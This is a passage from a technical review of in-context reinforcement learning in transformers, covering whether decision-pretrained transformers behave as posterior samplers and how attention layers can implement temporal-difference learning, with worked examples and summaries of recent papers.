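Decision pretraining trains a transformer to predict the best action in a task from a record of earlier actions and rewards. In theory, the result is a posterior sampler, which chooses each action with the probability that it is best, given the record. Trained transformers do not match this description exactly and fail almost every sensitive statistical test of it, but those tests are a poor measure of the size of the error. In prediction tasks where researchers have measured the error, it is often very small.

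### Why best-action labels should lead to posterior sampling

Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling from bandits to tasks with several states. At the start of an episode, the agent samples one task from its current belief and follows the best policy for that task until the episode ends.

A decision-pretrained transformer never draws a task, but its training labels can lead it to the same choices. In the earlier bandit where one lever pays 80% of the time and the other 30%, a win on the left lever raises the belief that left is better to about 0.73. Among training examples with this record, the label is therefore "left" in 73% of cases, and the loss is lowest when the network gives "left" a probability of 0.73. An agent that samples its action from this prediction pulls left as often as Thompson sampling does. In general, the best prediction after a record D is

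P(a | D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) π*_τ(a)

where τ is a possible task and π*_τ(a) is the probability of action a under the best policy for that task.

Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the network's choices have the same distribution as those of posterior sampling with the training distribution as the prior. The main assumption is that the network reproduces the training probabilities exactly for every record, which would take unlimited data and an expressive enough network. In tasks with several steps per episode, the network must also receive its earlier choices in the episode, so that it keeps acting on one guess about the task. The original method does not give the network these earlier choices.

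The proof also requires that the recorded actions depend only on earlier observations. If an expert who knew the task had chosen some of the pulls, how often a lever was pulled would itself be evidence of how good it is. When Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on such records, it behaved less like Thompson sampling and more like a cautious method that avoids levers with uncertain payouts.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* replaces the assumption of an exact fit with an error bound. For T pulls with rewards between −1 and 1, and n training records, the total expected reward of the network differs from that of Thompson sampling by at most

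c T² √R (√(log(N T/δ) / n) + √ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is a constant, N measures the size of the class of networks, and ε is the error of the best network in that class. R is larger when the training records differ more from those that Thompson sampling would produce. More data shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second. The bound is also loose. With 500 pulls and 80,000 training records, T²/√n is already about 884, while a win-or-lose bandit pays at most 500 in total. Unless c is very small, the bound guarantees nothing at this scale.

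### Two conditions that every posterior sampler meets

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained transformers behave as the theory predicts. They count a network as a posterior sampler if its action probabilities have the form

π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

for some prior over the hidden quantities θ and some fixed rule K that turns a draw of θ into an action. Thompson sampling is the case in which K always picks the best lever. Because any prior is allowed, a network that had learned the wrong prior could still pass.

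The first condition is sufficient-statistic invariance, which requires records with the same sufficient statistic to lead to the same action probabilities. For example, if the record in a two-lever bandit is left wins, left loses, right loses, left wins, Thompson sampling with a uniform prior pulls left next with probability 0.8. Reordering the record to right loses, left loses, left wins, left wins keeps the counts the same, so the probability must still be 0.8. When rewards follow a normal distribution with a known variance, the sufficient statistic is the number of pulls and the total reward on each lever, so rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 on a lever must have the same effect as two rewards of 0.5.

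The other condition is the martingale property, which rules out drift. If the agent extends the record with its own predictions, its action probabilities may rise or fall, but on average they must stay where they were. In the example, a Bayesian agent predicts a win on the left lever with probability 0.6. A win would raise the probability of choosing left to 6/7, and a loss would lower it to 5/7. The average is

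0.6 × 6/7 + 0.4 × 5/7 = 0.8

The average is also 0.8 if the agent pulls right. An agent whose probability went to 0.9 after a win and 0.75 after a loss would average 0.84, so it would drift towards the left lever based on evidence it had generated itself.

### The tests on three kinds of bandit

Chen and colleagues used small transformers, with four layers and 32 numbers per token, and three kinds of bandit. The Gaussian bandits had five levers with normally distributed rewards, and the Bernoulli bandits had five levers that either won or lost. The linear bandits had ten levers, each described by two known numbers. A lever's average reward was a weighted sum of its two numbers, and the hidden weights were the same for every lever.

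For each invariance test, the researchers sampled 5,000 new bandits with one record each and compared the network's action probabilities before and after changing the record. One change sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward. The other replaced the rewards on each lever with that lever's average plus random noise, adjusted to keep the total the same. The researchers used only sorting for Bernoulli bandits, because their rewards can only be 0 or 1. Some records came from a preset policy and others from the network's own play.

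The original network (DPT) predicts no rewards, so it cannot extend a record by itself. For the drift tests, Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the best lever and the reward from it. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. In each test, they generated 5,000 continuations of a single record.

| Network | Invariance tests rejected | Drift tests rejected |
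|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | cannot be run |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

At the 5% threshold, a perfect posterior sampler would fail about one test in twenty. The two drift tests that did not reject the null hypothesis were both for GDPT on Bernoulli bandits, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the record could not affect their output, and tested them on Gaussian bandits. Sorting the record then had no effect, but every reward-replacement test and every drift test still rejected, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the rejections.

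### How large are the departures?

Many of the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but with 5,000 samples even a tiny difference can produce such a number. With two levers, the test statistic would be

T² = 5,000 × (average difference / standard deviation of the differences)²

If sorting raised the probability of pulling left by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.003, T² would be about 556 and the p-value about 10⁻¹²², even though the change would be too small to notice by watching the agent play.

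The p-values can be converted into the average difference relative to its scatter. When DPT received sorted records of 50 pulls from a preset policy in Gaussian bandits, the p-value was 3 × 10⁻¹¹², or about 0.32 standard deviations. The weakest rejection for DPT, on linear bandits, corresponds to about 0.08. These figures measure how consistent the shifts are, but not how large they are in probability. Averaging can also hide large changes, since a rise of 0.1 on half the records would cancel a fall of 0.1 on the others.

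A more direct measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0.1 between an agent that pulls the left of two levers with probability 0.8 and one that pulls it with probability 0.7. Chen and colleagues plotted this distance between their networks and Thompson sampling. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, although the distance stayed above zero on preset records. Both can be true because some differences in action probabilities barely affect the reward. If two levers have average rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, moving a tenth of the pulls from one to the other changes the overall average by only 0.001.

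Part of the distance may also come from the Thompson sampler used for comparison. Lee and colleagues' sampler for Gaussian bandits has a Gaussian prior, although the levers' true averages are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If Chen and colleagues used the same sampler, even a network with the correct prior would differ from it.

### Problems with the tests

Even a perfect network could fail the DPT′ drift tests, because DPT′ learns to predict the reward from the best lever. When it extends a record, the rewards are therefore too high for ordinary pulls. In the four-pull example, the right lever should win a third of the time, but it wins 62% of the time in the cases where it is the best lever. If a perfect Thompson sampler extended its record with such rewards, its average probability of pulling left would fall from 0.80 to 0.79 after one step.

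GDPT avoids this problem, but in Gaussian bandits it may have learned its actions from a sampler that assumed one prior and its rewards from bandits drawn from another, which would also cause drift. Its tests on Bernoulli bandits are probably the least confounded. In those tests, the evidence of drift was weak for some short starting records, but every p-value was below 10⁻²³ for records of 200 pulls or more. Some drift therefore seems real, at least from the starting records tested.

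The invariance tests use very unusual records. If 50 different rewards arrive in random order, the chance that they are sorted is less than one in 10⁶⁴. The replacement noise ranges from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, while the rewards in training had a standard deviation of 0.3 around each lever's average. Training hardly penalises errors on such records. The failures still contradict the claim of exact posterior sampling, which covers every record, but they may be weak evidence of how an agent behaves on typical records.

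Chen and colleagues chose unusual changes because shuffling a randomly collected record gives another equally typical record. The average difference would therefore be zero by symmetry, even for a network that was sensitive to order. Averaging the absolute differences after random shuffles would avoid this problem and also give an effect size.

### Exact and approximate Bayesian behaviour

The evidence that recurrent agents are Bayes-optimal comes from a looser test. Mikulik and colleagues measured how close their networks' behaviour was to optimal, and with enough samples a test for exact equality would probably have rejected those networks too. The opposite conclusions about recurrent agents and transformers therefore don't show that transformers are less Bayesian.

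Transformers can also match Bayesian predictors very closely. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers to predict random sequences and compared them with a Bayesian predictor that knew the distribution of the sources. One network learned from coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another from coins of every bias. On new 20% and 80% coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, and the difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

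A match between a model's predictions and a Bayesian predictor's is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference after a long sequence, because the raw frequencies then give nearly the same predictions. After three heads in four flips, the raw frequency of heads is 0.75, while Bayes' rule with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 0.67. After 192 heads in 256 flips, the two values are 0.750 and 0.748. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) found that the language model Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were clearly closer to a Bayesian predictor's than to the raw frequencies after four coin flips, but that the Bayesian and frequency predictions were almost indistinguishable after 256.

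Chlon and colleagues also measured how much sensitivity to order worsens predictions. They trained small transformers on coin flips, using different ways to mark each flip's position. Reordering the flips typically changed the predictions by 0.001 or less. The networks' predictions were worse than a standard Bayesian predictor's by about 0.002 bits per flip on average over different orders, and by at most 0.01 bits in the worst order sampled. A test for exact invariance could reject all of these networks, even though for most purposes they predict almost as well as a Bayesian predictor.

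Language models can also fail the drift test. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found systematic violations in several of them. Their work inspired the tests on bandits.

### What could cause the departures?

A network may be too small, or have too little training, to use all the structure in its tasks. In another experiment by Feder and Urbanke, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently, and the assignment of symbols to pairs differed in every sequence. The table shows how much the loss per symbol, after 1,024 symbols, exceeded that of a predictor given the source.

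| Predictor | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers | 0.134–0.143 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training | 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that uses the pairs | 0.038 |

The small networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor with a cruder model of the task. The large networks came within about 0.002 bits of the full Bayesian predictor, which implies an average total variation distance of at most 0.03 from it.

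The bandit transformers may have been too small in the same way. *Transformers as Decision Makers* shows how a transformer can implement Thompson sampling for linear bandits, but the number of layers its construction needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulls. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 200 pulls would require about 14 layers, and the tested networks had four. Other constructions may need fewer layers, but repeating the tests on larger networks would show whether size matters.

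A network may also mix two Bayesian strategies in a non-Bayesian way. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained transformers on a limited set of tasks and compared them with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor has a prior over only the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor has a prior over the wider task distribution. A weighted average of the two predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, with a mean correlation of 0.97 when the task was to predict draws from an urn. The weights depended on the amount of training and the number of training tasks, but did not change as the context grew.

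Fixed weights of this kind cause drift. Suppose the memorizing part knows only a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the generalizing part considers every bias equally likely, and each has a weight of one half. The first prediction is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70. After a head the next prediction is 0.783, and after a tail it is 0.617. If the network generates the first flip itself, the average is

0.7 × 0.783 + 0.3 × 0.617 ≈ 0.733

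A true Bayesian would shift weight to whichever predictor had predicted the flip better, and its average would stay at 0.70. Such a mixture could explain drift but not the failures under sorting, because both predictors depend only on the counts. It is also a less likely explanation for transformers trained on 80,000 or more different bandits, because the two predictors should nearly agree with that many tasks.

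Transformers may also depart from Bayesian behavior on unfamiliar data. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) reconstructed a transformer's implicit belief by having it continue the same sequence many times. For coin flips, the share of heads in each completed sequence is one draw from the transformer's belief about the coin's bias. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the draws closely followed the correct Bayesian distribution. But when they gave data from a new regression task to a transformer trained on only eight, its implicit belief matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network had stopped behaving as a Bayesian or the method had failed. The method relies on the network's continuations being consistent with its beliefs, so drift like that in the bandit transformers would make the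 results harder to interpret.

None of these behavioural tests identifies the algorithm that a network runs instead of posterior sampling. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) identified the algorithms for a simpler task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, and cut the connections between components one at a time to see which mattered. Early in training, the first attention layer averaged over the whole sequence, and the network predicted symbols from their overall frequencies without using their order, which Bayesian prediction needs for this task. When the training sequences came from enough different sources, the network later switched abruptly to a better method. The first layer then linked each symbol to the one before it, and the second found earlier occurrences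 of the current symbol and collected the symbols that had followed them. With fewer sources, the network instead learned to identify which source a sequence came from and recall that source's probabilities.

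## Can a transformer carry out temporal-difference learning in one forward pass?

With suitable weights, a transformer can carry out temporal-difference (TD) learning in one forward pass, making one update per layer. Small transformers trained only to estimate values have learned those weights. Researchers can therefore read the algorithm from the trained weights, whereas with the bandit transformers they had to infer it from behaviour. The finding concerns only policy evaluation, so the network never chooses an action.

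### The TD error and the batch update

Once the policy is fixed, a task comes down to a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the rewards. On average, the value of a state should equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward R, the TD error measures how far the current estimate v is from satisfying this condition:

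δ = R + γv(s′) − v(s)

TD learning raises v(s) when δ is positive, meaning the move went better than v(s) implied, and lowers it when δ is negative. Because the target R + γv(s′) contains an estimate, TD can learn from a single move, whereas Monte Carlo methods wait for the whole return and use that as the target.

With many states, a separate value for each becomes impractical. A common solution is to describe each state by d numbers, its features φ(s), and to estimate its value as the weighted sum w·φ(s). Learning then means adjusting w. Given a record of n moves, batch TD computes every TD error with the current w and makes one combined correction:

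w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ δⱼφⱼ

Here φⱼ is the features of the state where move j began, and α is the step size. Batch TD then recomputes the errors with the new w and repeats the correction on the same record.

The target also depends on w, but TD treats it as fixed, so the update is not the gradient of the squared TD error. The residual gradient method accounts for that dependence by replacing φⱼ in the update with φⱼ − γφ′ⱼ, where φ′ⱼ are the features of the next state.

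### One layer, one update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues give their linear-attention transformer a matrix with one column for each move and a final column for the query state, whose value the network should estimate:

| | Move 1 | … | Move n | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the current state | φ₁ | … | φₙ | φ_q |
| Discounted features of the next state | γφ′₁ | … | γφ′ₙ | 0 |
| Bottom entry | R₁ | … | Rₙ | 0 |

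If Z is this matrix, each layer computes

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

The matrices P and Q contain the layer's trainable weights. The fixed mask M stops the query column from influencing any other column. In block form, the weights that produce TD are

P = [0 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 1]  and  Q = [−αI αI 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 0]

where semicolons separate rows of blocks and I is the identity matrix. The layer then works as follows:

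1. Q matches column i with column j and gives the score αφᵢ·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ).
2. P discards everything in column i except its bottom entry, yᵢ.
3. The layer multiplies each yᵢ by the matching score, averages over the n moves, and adds the result to the bottom entry of column j:

yⱼ ← yⱼ + (α/n) Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ)

The features never change, because P writes only to the bottom row.

The bottom row always contains the current TD errors. At the start w is 0, so every state's estimated value is 0 and the TD error of move j is its reward Rⱼ, which is the entry in the prompt. Suppose the bottom row contains the TD errors at some later layer. Then the correction Δw that batch TD would make to w is (α/n) Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ, and the layer adds Δw·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ) to yⱼ. This is the change in move j's TD error when w changes by Δw, so the new bottom row contains the new TD errors.

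The query column has no next state and no reward, so each layer adds −Δw·φ_q to the column's bottom entry. After L layers, that entry equals −w·φ_q, the negative of the query state's estimated value, and the network reverses the sign to produce its output. Wang, Blaser and colleagues compared the transformer with ordinary batch TD numerically and found that the two still agreed to within about 10⁻¹⁰ after 40 layers.

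The TD errors appear directly in the activations, but the vector w does not. A researcher who assumed that a TD learner must store w and trained a probe for it could therefore miss the algorithm.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has two states. State A always leads to B with a reward of 0, B always leads to A with a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The true values satisfy v(A) = 0.5v(B) and v(B) = 1 + 0.5v(A), so v(A) = 2/3 and v(B) = 4/3.

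State A has features (1, 0) and state B has features (0, 1), so w lists the values of the two states. The record contains one move from each state. With n = 2 and α = 2, the factor α/n is 1, so each layer replaces a state's value with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The columns of the prompt, read from top to bottom, are (1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0) for the move from A, (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 1) for the move from B, and (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for a query about A.

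In the first layer only the move from B has a bottom entry other than 0. Its score with the move from A is (0, 1)·(−1, 0.5) = 0.5, so the bottom entry for A rises from 0 to 0.5. Its score with itself is (0, 1)·(0.5, −1) = −1, so its own entry falls from 1 to 0. Its score with the query is 0, because A and B have no features in common. The next layers continue in the same way:

| Layers completed | TD error for A | TD error for B | Query entry | Estimates for (A, B) |
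|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.5 | (0.5, 1.25) |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | −0.625 | (0.625, 1.25) |

The reward at B reaches the estimate for A only in the second layer and returns to the estimate for B in the third. Depth therefore limits how far ahead the network can take rewards into account. In this example the largest error is multiplied by γ in each layer, falling from 4/3 at the start to 1/12 after four layers. With γ = 0.9, the same procedure would need 22 layers to reduce the error to a tenth of its starting value. A longer record gives better averages in tasks with random moves, but it would not remove the limit set by depth.

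Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved the general version of this result. If the prompt lists every state once, together with the average features of its next state, the output approaches the true value as the number of layers grows. Constructing such a prompt requires knowing the transition probabilities. If the prompt contains sampled transitions instead, the sample limits how accurate the estimates can be.

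### Other algorithms in the same architecture

Small changes to the construction produce other algorithms. Putting αI and −αI into two more blocks of Q gives the residual gradient method. A different mask gives TD(λ), a version of TD that also passes each error back to earlier states. With a second attention head and an extra row for intermediate results, the network can estimate undiscounted values relative to the average reward per step.

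These algorithms make different estimates, so it matters which one a network runs. In the worked example, one residual gradient layer with the same step size would give (−0.5, 1) instead of TD's (0, 1). The residual gradient layer lowers A's value because doing so also reduces the error for the move from B, whose target contains v(A). When moves are random, the simple form of the residual gradient method generally settles on the wrong values, because the error it minimizes includes chance variation in the next state.

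All of these constructions multiply information from one move by information from another, which attention does in every layer. Wang, Blaser and colleagues point out that a recurrent network without nonlinear activations cannot do this, because its output is just a weighted sum of its inputs. They also trained a nonlinear recurrent network with three layers of four units to estimate values, and its estimates got worse as the record grew.

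That failure may have more to do with the network's size than with its recurrence. With four features, batch TD needs 20 averages from the record, 16 of products of current features with φ − γφ′ and four of products of features with rewards. The recurrent network had only 12 hidden units to store them.

### What training produced

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training would produce them, Wang, Blaser and colleagues used random variants of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. The chain has ten states in a row. Each move goes one or two states forward, until the last state leads back to a random one. For every training task, they drew new transition probabilities, rewards and four random features per state, and they set γ to 0.9.

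The transformer had three layers that shared the same P and Q. With four features, each matrix has 9 × 9 entries, so training could adjust 162 numbers, and the experimenters did not force any of them to be zero. The network received 30 moves at a time and estimated the value of a state just after them. The outer loop, also a TD method, compared this estimate with the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the following state, and changed P and Q to reduce the difference.

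After 4,000 training tasks, the weights closely matched the construction. The bottom-right entry of P was large and the rest were near zero. Q had a negative diagonal in its upper-left block, a positive diagonal in the block beside it, and values near zero elsewhere. These values are averages over 30 training runs from different random starting weights.

The match is only up to scale, because P and Q appear only as a product. Doubling one and halving the other, or reversing the signs of both, leaves the network's output unchanged. Wang, Blaser and colleagues therefore rescaled the matrices before comparing them. An overall difference in scale would correspond to a different TD step size, which the construction does not specify.

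Networks with two or four shared layers also reached the TD weights, and the match improved with depth. Single-layer networks ended up with only the upper-left block of Q. That is enough for one update because all value estimates start at zero, so the next state's value contributes nothing.

Networks with separate weights in each layer behaved much like batch TD, but the block that processes the next state's features became weaker in the deeper layers. Wang, Blaser and colleagues suggest that the layers may have slightly different roles. A simpler explanation for the last layer is that this block only updates the TD errors in the context columns, which no later layer uses. The block therefore cannot affect the output, so training would not strengthen it.

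TD also emerged when the network trained on 10,000 tasks based on CartPole, a simulation in which a cart balances a pole. The tasks varied the cart's physics, and the training records were 250 moves long. The learned weights again matched the construction, with some noise. The tasks used random observations and rewards instead of CartPole's usual ones, so this experiment mainly tests whether TD emerges under more complicated dynamics.

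TD emerged only when both the features and the dynamics varied across training tasks. If both were constant, a network could store in its weights how much a reward in one state adds to the value of every other state, so it would need only the rewards from the record. It is less clear why fixing just one of them also prevents TD.

The residual gradient method never emerged, although the same architecture could have implemented it. The architecture alone therefore does not explain the result, since training selected one of at least two available algorithms.

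A later experiment by Wang, Chandra and Zhang makes it unlikely that the network simply copied TD from the outer loop, which also used it. They trained 30-layer networks with shared weights on 20,000 variants of Boyan's chain. They used TD to train some networks and Monte Carlo returns, obtained by simulating each task for 200 more steps, to train others. Over 20 runs, both methods led to the TD weights, with only mild noise. Monte Carlo training never uses one estimate to correct another, so the network must have learned to do this because it produced good values.

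### Why training might lead to the TD weights

A proof that the TD weights minimise a training loss would show that training would not tend to move away from them once it reached them, but it would not guarantee that training from random weights reaches them.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved a limited result about single-layer networks. They considered weights in which P has one entry η in its corner, and Q has cI in its upper-left block and c′I in the block below it, where I is the identity matrix. If training starts with weights of this form, the average update preserves the form, so the set of such weights is invariant.

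The proof relies on symmetry. It assumes that the features are independent of the dynamics and rewards, and that permuting the features or reversing their signs leaves their distribution unchanged. Every task that would increase a weight connecting two different features therefore has an equally likely mirror-image task that would decrease it by the same amount. Such weights stay at zero on average, and all the entries along a diagonal receive the same average update.

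It is easy to see how little this set pins down by writing out the value that such a network gives to the query state:

v(q) = −(η/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ(cφᵢ + c′γφ′ᵢ)·φ_q

If c′ is 0 and the product ηc is negative, this is the first step of TD. If c′ is −c, it is the first step of the residual gradient method, and if η is 0, the network gives every state a value of zero. The invariant set contains all three, so the theorem cannot explain why training selects TD. The first TD step uses only the immediate rewards and is identical to one step of ordinary regression that predicts the reward from the features. TD's distinctive feature, using one estimate to correct another, begins with the second layer.

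Wang, Chandra and Zhang extended the analysis to deep networks with shared weights. They measured the norm of the expected update, which is the size of the average change that training would make to the weights. This norm is never negative, so any weights that make it zero minimise it globally. They proved that, for both TD and Monte Carlo training, the norm at the TD weights approaches zero as the number of layers grows.

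The main step of the proof uses two rates to bound the average weight update. The average error in the network's estimates shrinks at least as fast as γᴸ, where L is the number of layers. The gradient, which determines how strongly an error changes the weights, grows no faster than roughly L². The average update is therefore at most about L²γᴸ, which goes to zero as L grows. But this bound is small only for very deep networks. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out constant factors, it is about 38 for 30 layers and 0.27 for 100, so it gives no useful guarantee at the depth used in the experiments.

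A zero average update also doesn't imply good predictions. If P and Q are both zero, the network gives every state a value of zero, and small changes to either matrix alone don't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the average update, so a useless network would also be a global minimiser by this measure. The theorem excludes this case by fixing the bottom-right entry of P at 1 and most other entries at 0. The TD weights are one minimiser within this restricted set, but the theorem doesn't establish whether there are others.

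Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing that training converges. In *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that if the training tasks are diverse enough, training on an auxiliary objective always leads to the TD update. This objective has a single minimum, which makes it easier to analyse, but it is not the loss used in the experiments on Boyan's chain.

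*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that training a network that also improves a policy reaches the right weights if it starts close enough to them. In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026) prove a similar local result for a network that learns from the updates of a teacher algorithm. None of these theorems covers ordinary value training from random weights. The evidence that such training leads to TD is still experimental, though results agree well across experiments.

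### Standard softmax attention

Linear attention makes the construction simple because its scores can be negative, so one move can lower the TD error of another. In standard attention, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the same P and Q no longer produce TD.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, solve this problem with a modified algorithm that they call weighted softmax TD. It updates the value of each state s by

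v(s) ← v(s) + Σₖ Kₖ(s)δₖ

where Kₖ(s) is the attention that s pays to move k. This attention is greatest for moves that began in states with similar features. A state therefore learns from the TD errors of similar states as well as its own.

The construction uses two extra rows as memory, one for the value of each state and one for the discounted value of the next state. One attention head computes each TD error as the reward plus the discounted next value minus the current value, then adds a weighted sum of these errors to the value row. A second head computes the same sum, multiplies it by γ and shifts it one column back, so that each state's column also receives the discounted change in the next state's value. The shift is built into the architecture, so the network does not have to learn it.

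In the worked example, a state's own move gets a weight of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the other move gets 0.27. The first layer therefore applies part of the error at B to A and produces the estimates (0.27, 0.73), where linear attention gave (0, 1).

Too much spillover could prevent the estimates from settling. Xie, Chen and colleagues prove convergence under a contraction condition, which ensures that every layer brings the estimates closer to the true values, apart from sampling error. When states appear in the record at their long-run frequencies, the condition requires more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention to go to moves that began in that state. With γ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.75, so the example just misses it. Its estimates still converge, to 2/3 and 4/3, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

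The condition is harder to meet when future rewards matter more. With γ = 0.9, each state must place more than 95% of its attention on itself. If there are ten equally common states and different states have a match score of zero, a state's match score with itself must exceed 5.1. Even then, the guaranteed reduction in error is less than 5% per layer, down to a floor that depends on the length of the record.

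The paper also proves that the constructed weights globally minimise the norm of the expected update, but only in a limit where the record becomes infinitely long before the network becomes infinitely deep. The order matters because one term in the bound is proportional to L(2 + γ)²ᴸ/n, where L is the number of layers and n is the number of moves in the record. With γ = 0.9 and constant factors left out, this term is small only if the record has far more than 1,800 moves for a three-layer network, or far more than 10¹⁵ for a 15-layer network.

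The training evidence for softmax attention is also weaker. Xie, Chen and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 3,000 variants of Boyan's chain, using five random seeds and fixing some weights so that the network could not overwrite its inputs. The learned weights had the expected signs and a strong diagonal. However, the published matrices come from the point in training when they best matched the construction, so they do not show that training settles there. The three signs that define the TD error emerged only after each state had begun to attend mainly to itself, which fits the role of the contraction condition.

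Earlier, Wang, Blaser and colleagues had trained softmax transformers but had no matching construction, so they could compare only the transformers' outputs with those of batch TD. The value estimates were similar but responded differently to small changes in the query's features. This difference shrank when the true values were a weighted sum of the features. Batch TD represents values as such a sum, whereas a softmax network can also represent curved relationships.

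Nonlinear attention can also be an advantage for the same reason. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses exponential scores without normalizing them to add up to 1. Each layer then performs kernel TD, which estimates the value of a state from its similarity to the states in the record and needs no weighted sum of features. As in the linear case, the bottom row contains the TD errors after every layer. With one set of weights, this transformer reduced the TD error on several simulated robot tasks, including moving objects and pressing buttons. The construction adds the same constant to all value estimates, which makes them wrong but would not affect a comparison between two states.

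### What the prompt supplies

In the linear-attention experiments, part of the TD computation is already done in the prompt. Each state is placed directly above its successor, the successor's features are multiplied by γ, and the query column is marked. An agent acting in the world would normally receive its states, actions and rewards one after another, so it would have to assemble each transition before it could compute a TD error. The results show that a transformer can learn to combine these prearranged parts correctly, but not that it would learn the whole procedure from an unprocessed sequence.

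A network may also reorganise its record in ways that hide the algorithm. After L updates in a setting like the worked example, the estimates are a sum of L terms: the rewards, the discounted rewards one move later, and so on. In that example the terms are (0, 1), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.25) and (0.125, 0), which lie along two directions. Zhao and colleagues prove that a transformer can reproduce the TD estimates exactly with one token for each independent direction, however many moves the record contains.

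In one test, the record had 2,000 moves between 24 states, and 12 tokens were enough to reproduce 30 updates. The task data took about 2.5 kibibytes of memory, compared with 383 kibibytes for the construction of Wang, Blaser and colleagues. A trained network that compressed its context like this would still be running TD, but probing it for a separate TD error at each move would not reveal those errors.

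Depth no longer limits the number of updates if the transformer writes out its intermediate results as tokens. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a single linear-attention layer generates a series of tokens, each containing the vector w after one more batch TD update. Here w is stored explicitly, and each update takes one forward pass. The error falls by a roughly constant factor per token until it reaches a floor set by the length of the record.

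In all experiments on Boyan's chain and CartPole, a fixed policy generated the record, and the network's estimates did not affect what happened next. An agent that chooses its own actions has a harder problem, because it must compare actions whose outcomes it may not have seen, and each change in its policy changes the values it is trying to estimate. Constructions exist for methods that address this problem, such as SARSA and actor-critic learning, but they need more than the two diagonal blocks that suffice for TD.

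## Does the temporal-difference finding extend to choosing actions and to language models?

The temporal-difference (TD) finding extends only partly to choosing actions and to language models. A linear-attention block can learn to compute the updates of SARSA and actor-critic, two standard methods for choosing actions, but only when it is trained on examples of those updates, and a surrounding program performs much of the remaining computation. Large language models contain signals that resemble TD errors, and removing these signals makes the models worse at learning from reward. No study has yet traced how a language model computes such a signal or uses it to revise a value.

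### Two ways to improve a policy

An agent that chooses actions has to compare them, so SARSA estimates a value for every pair of state and action. The action value q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. If the estimate is a weighted sum of features, q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), the batch update is

δᵢ = Rᵢ + γq(s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) − q(sᵢ, aᵢ)

w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢφ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

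Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. The update is the same as the TD update for value estimation, except that it uses state-action pairs instead of states.

Suppose the agent goes left in state A, receives nothing, arrives in B and goes right. If γ is 0.5 and the current estimates are 0.2 for left in A and 1 for right in B, the TD error is 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3. With a step size of 0.2 and a separate estimate for each state-action pair, the estimated value of going left in A rises to 0.26.

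A separate rule turns the estimates into a policy. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but takes a random action with a small probability ε. Better estimates then lead to better actions, which produce new data for the next update. Q-learning, a closely related method, uses the highest estimate in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. If some other action in B had an estimate of 2, the error in the example would be 0.8 instead of 0.3.

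Actor-critic learning stores the policy separately. The critic estimates state values v(s) = w·φ(s) by ordinary TD learning. The actor has its own parameters λ and takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(λ·ψ(s, a)), where ψ(s, a) are features of the state and action. The same TD errors drive both updates:

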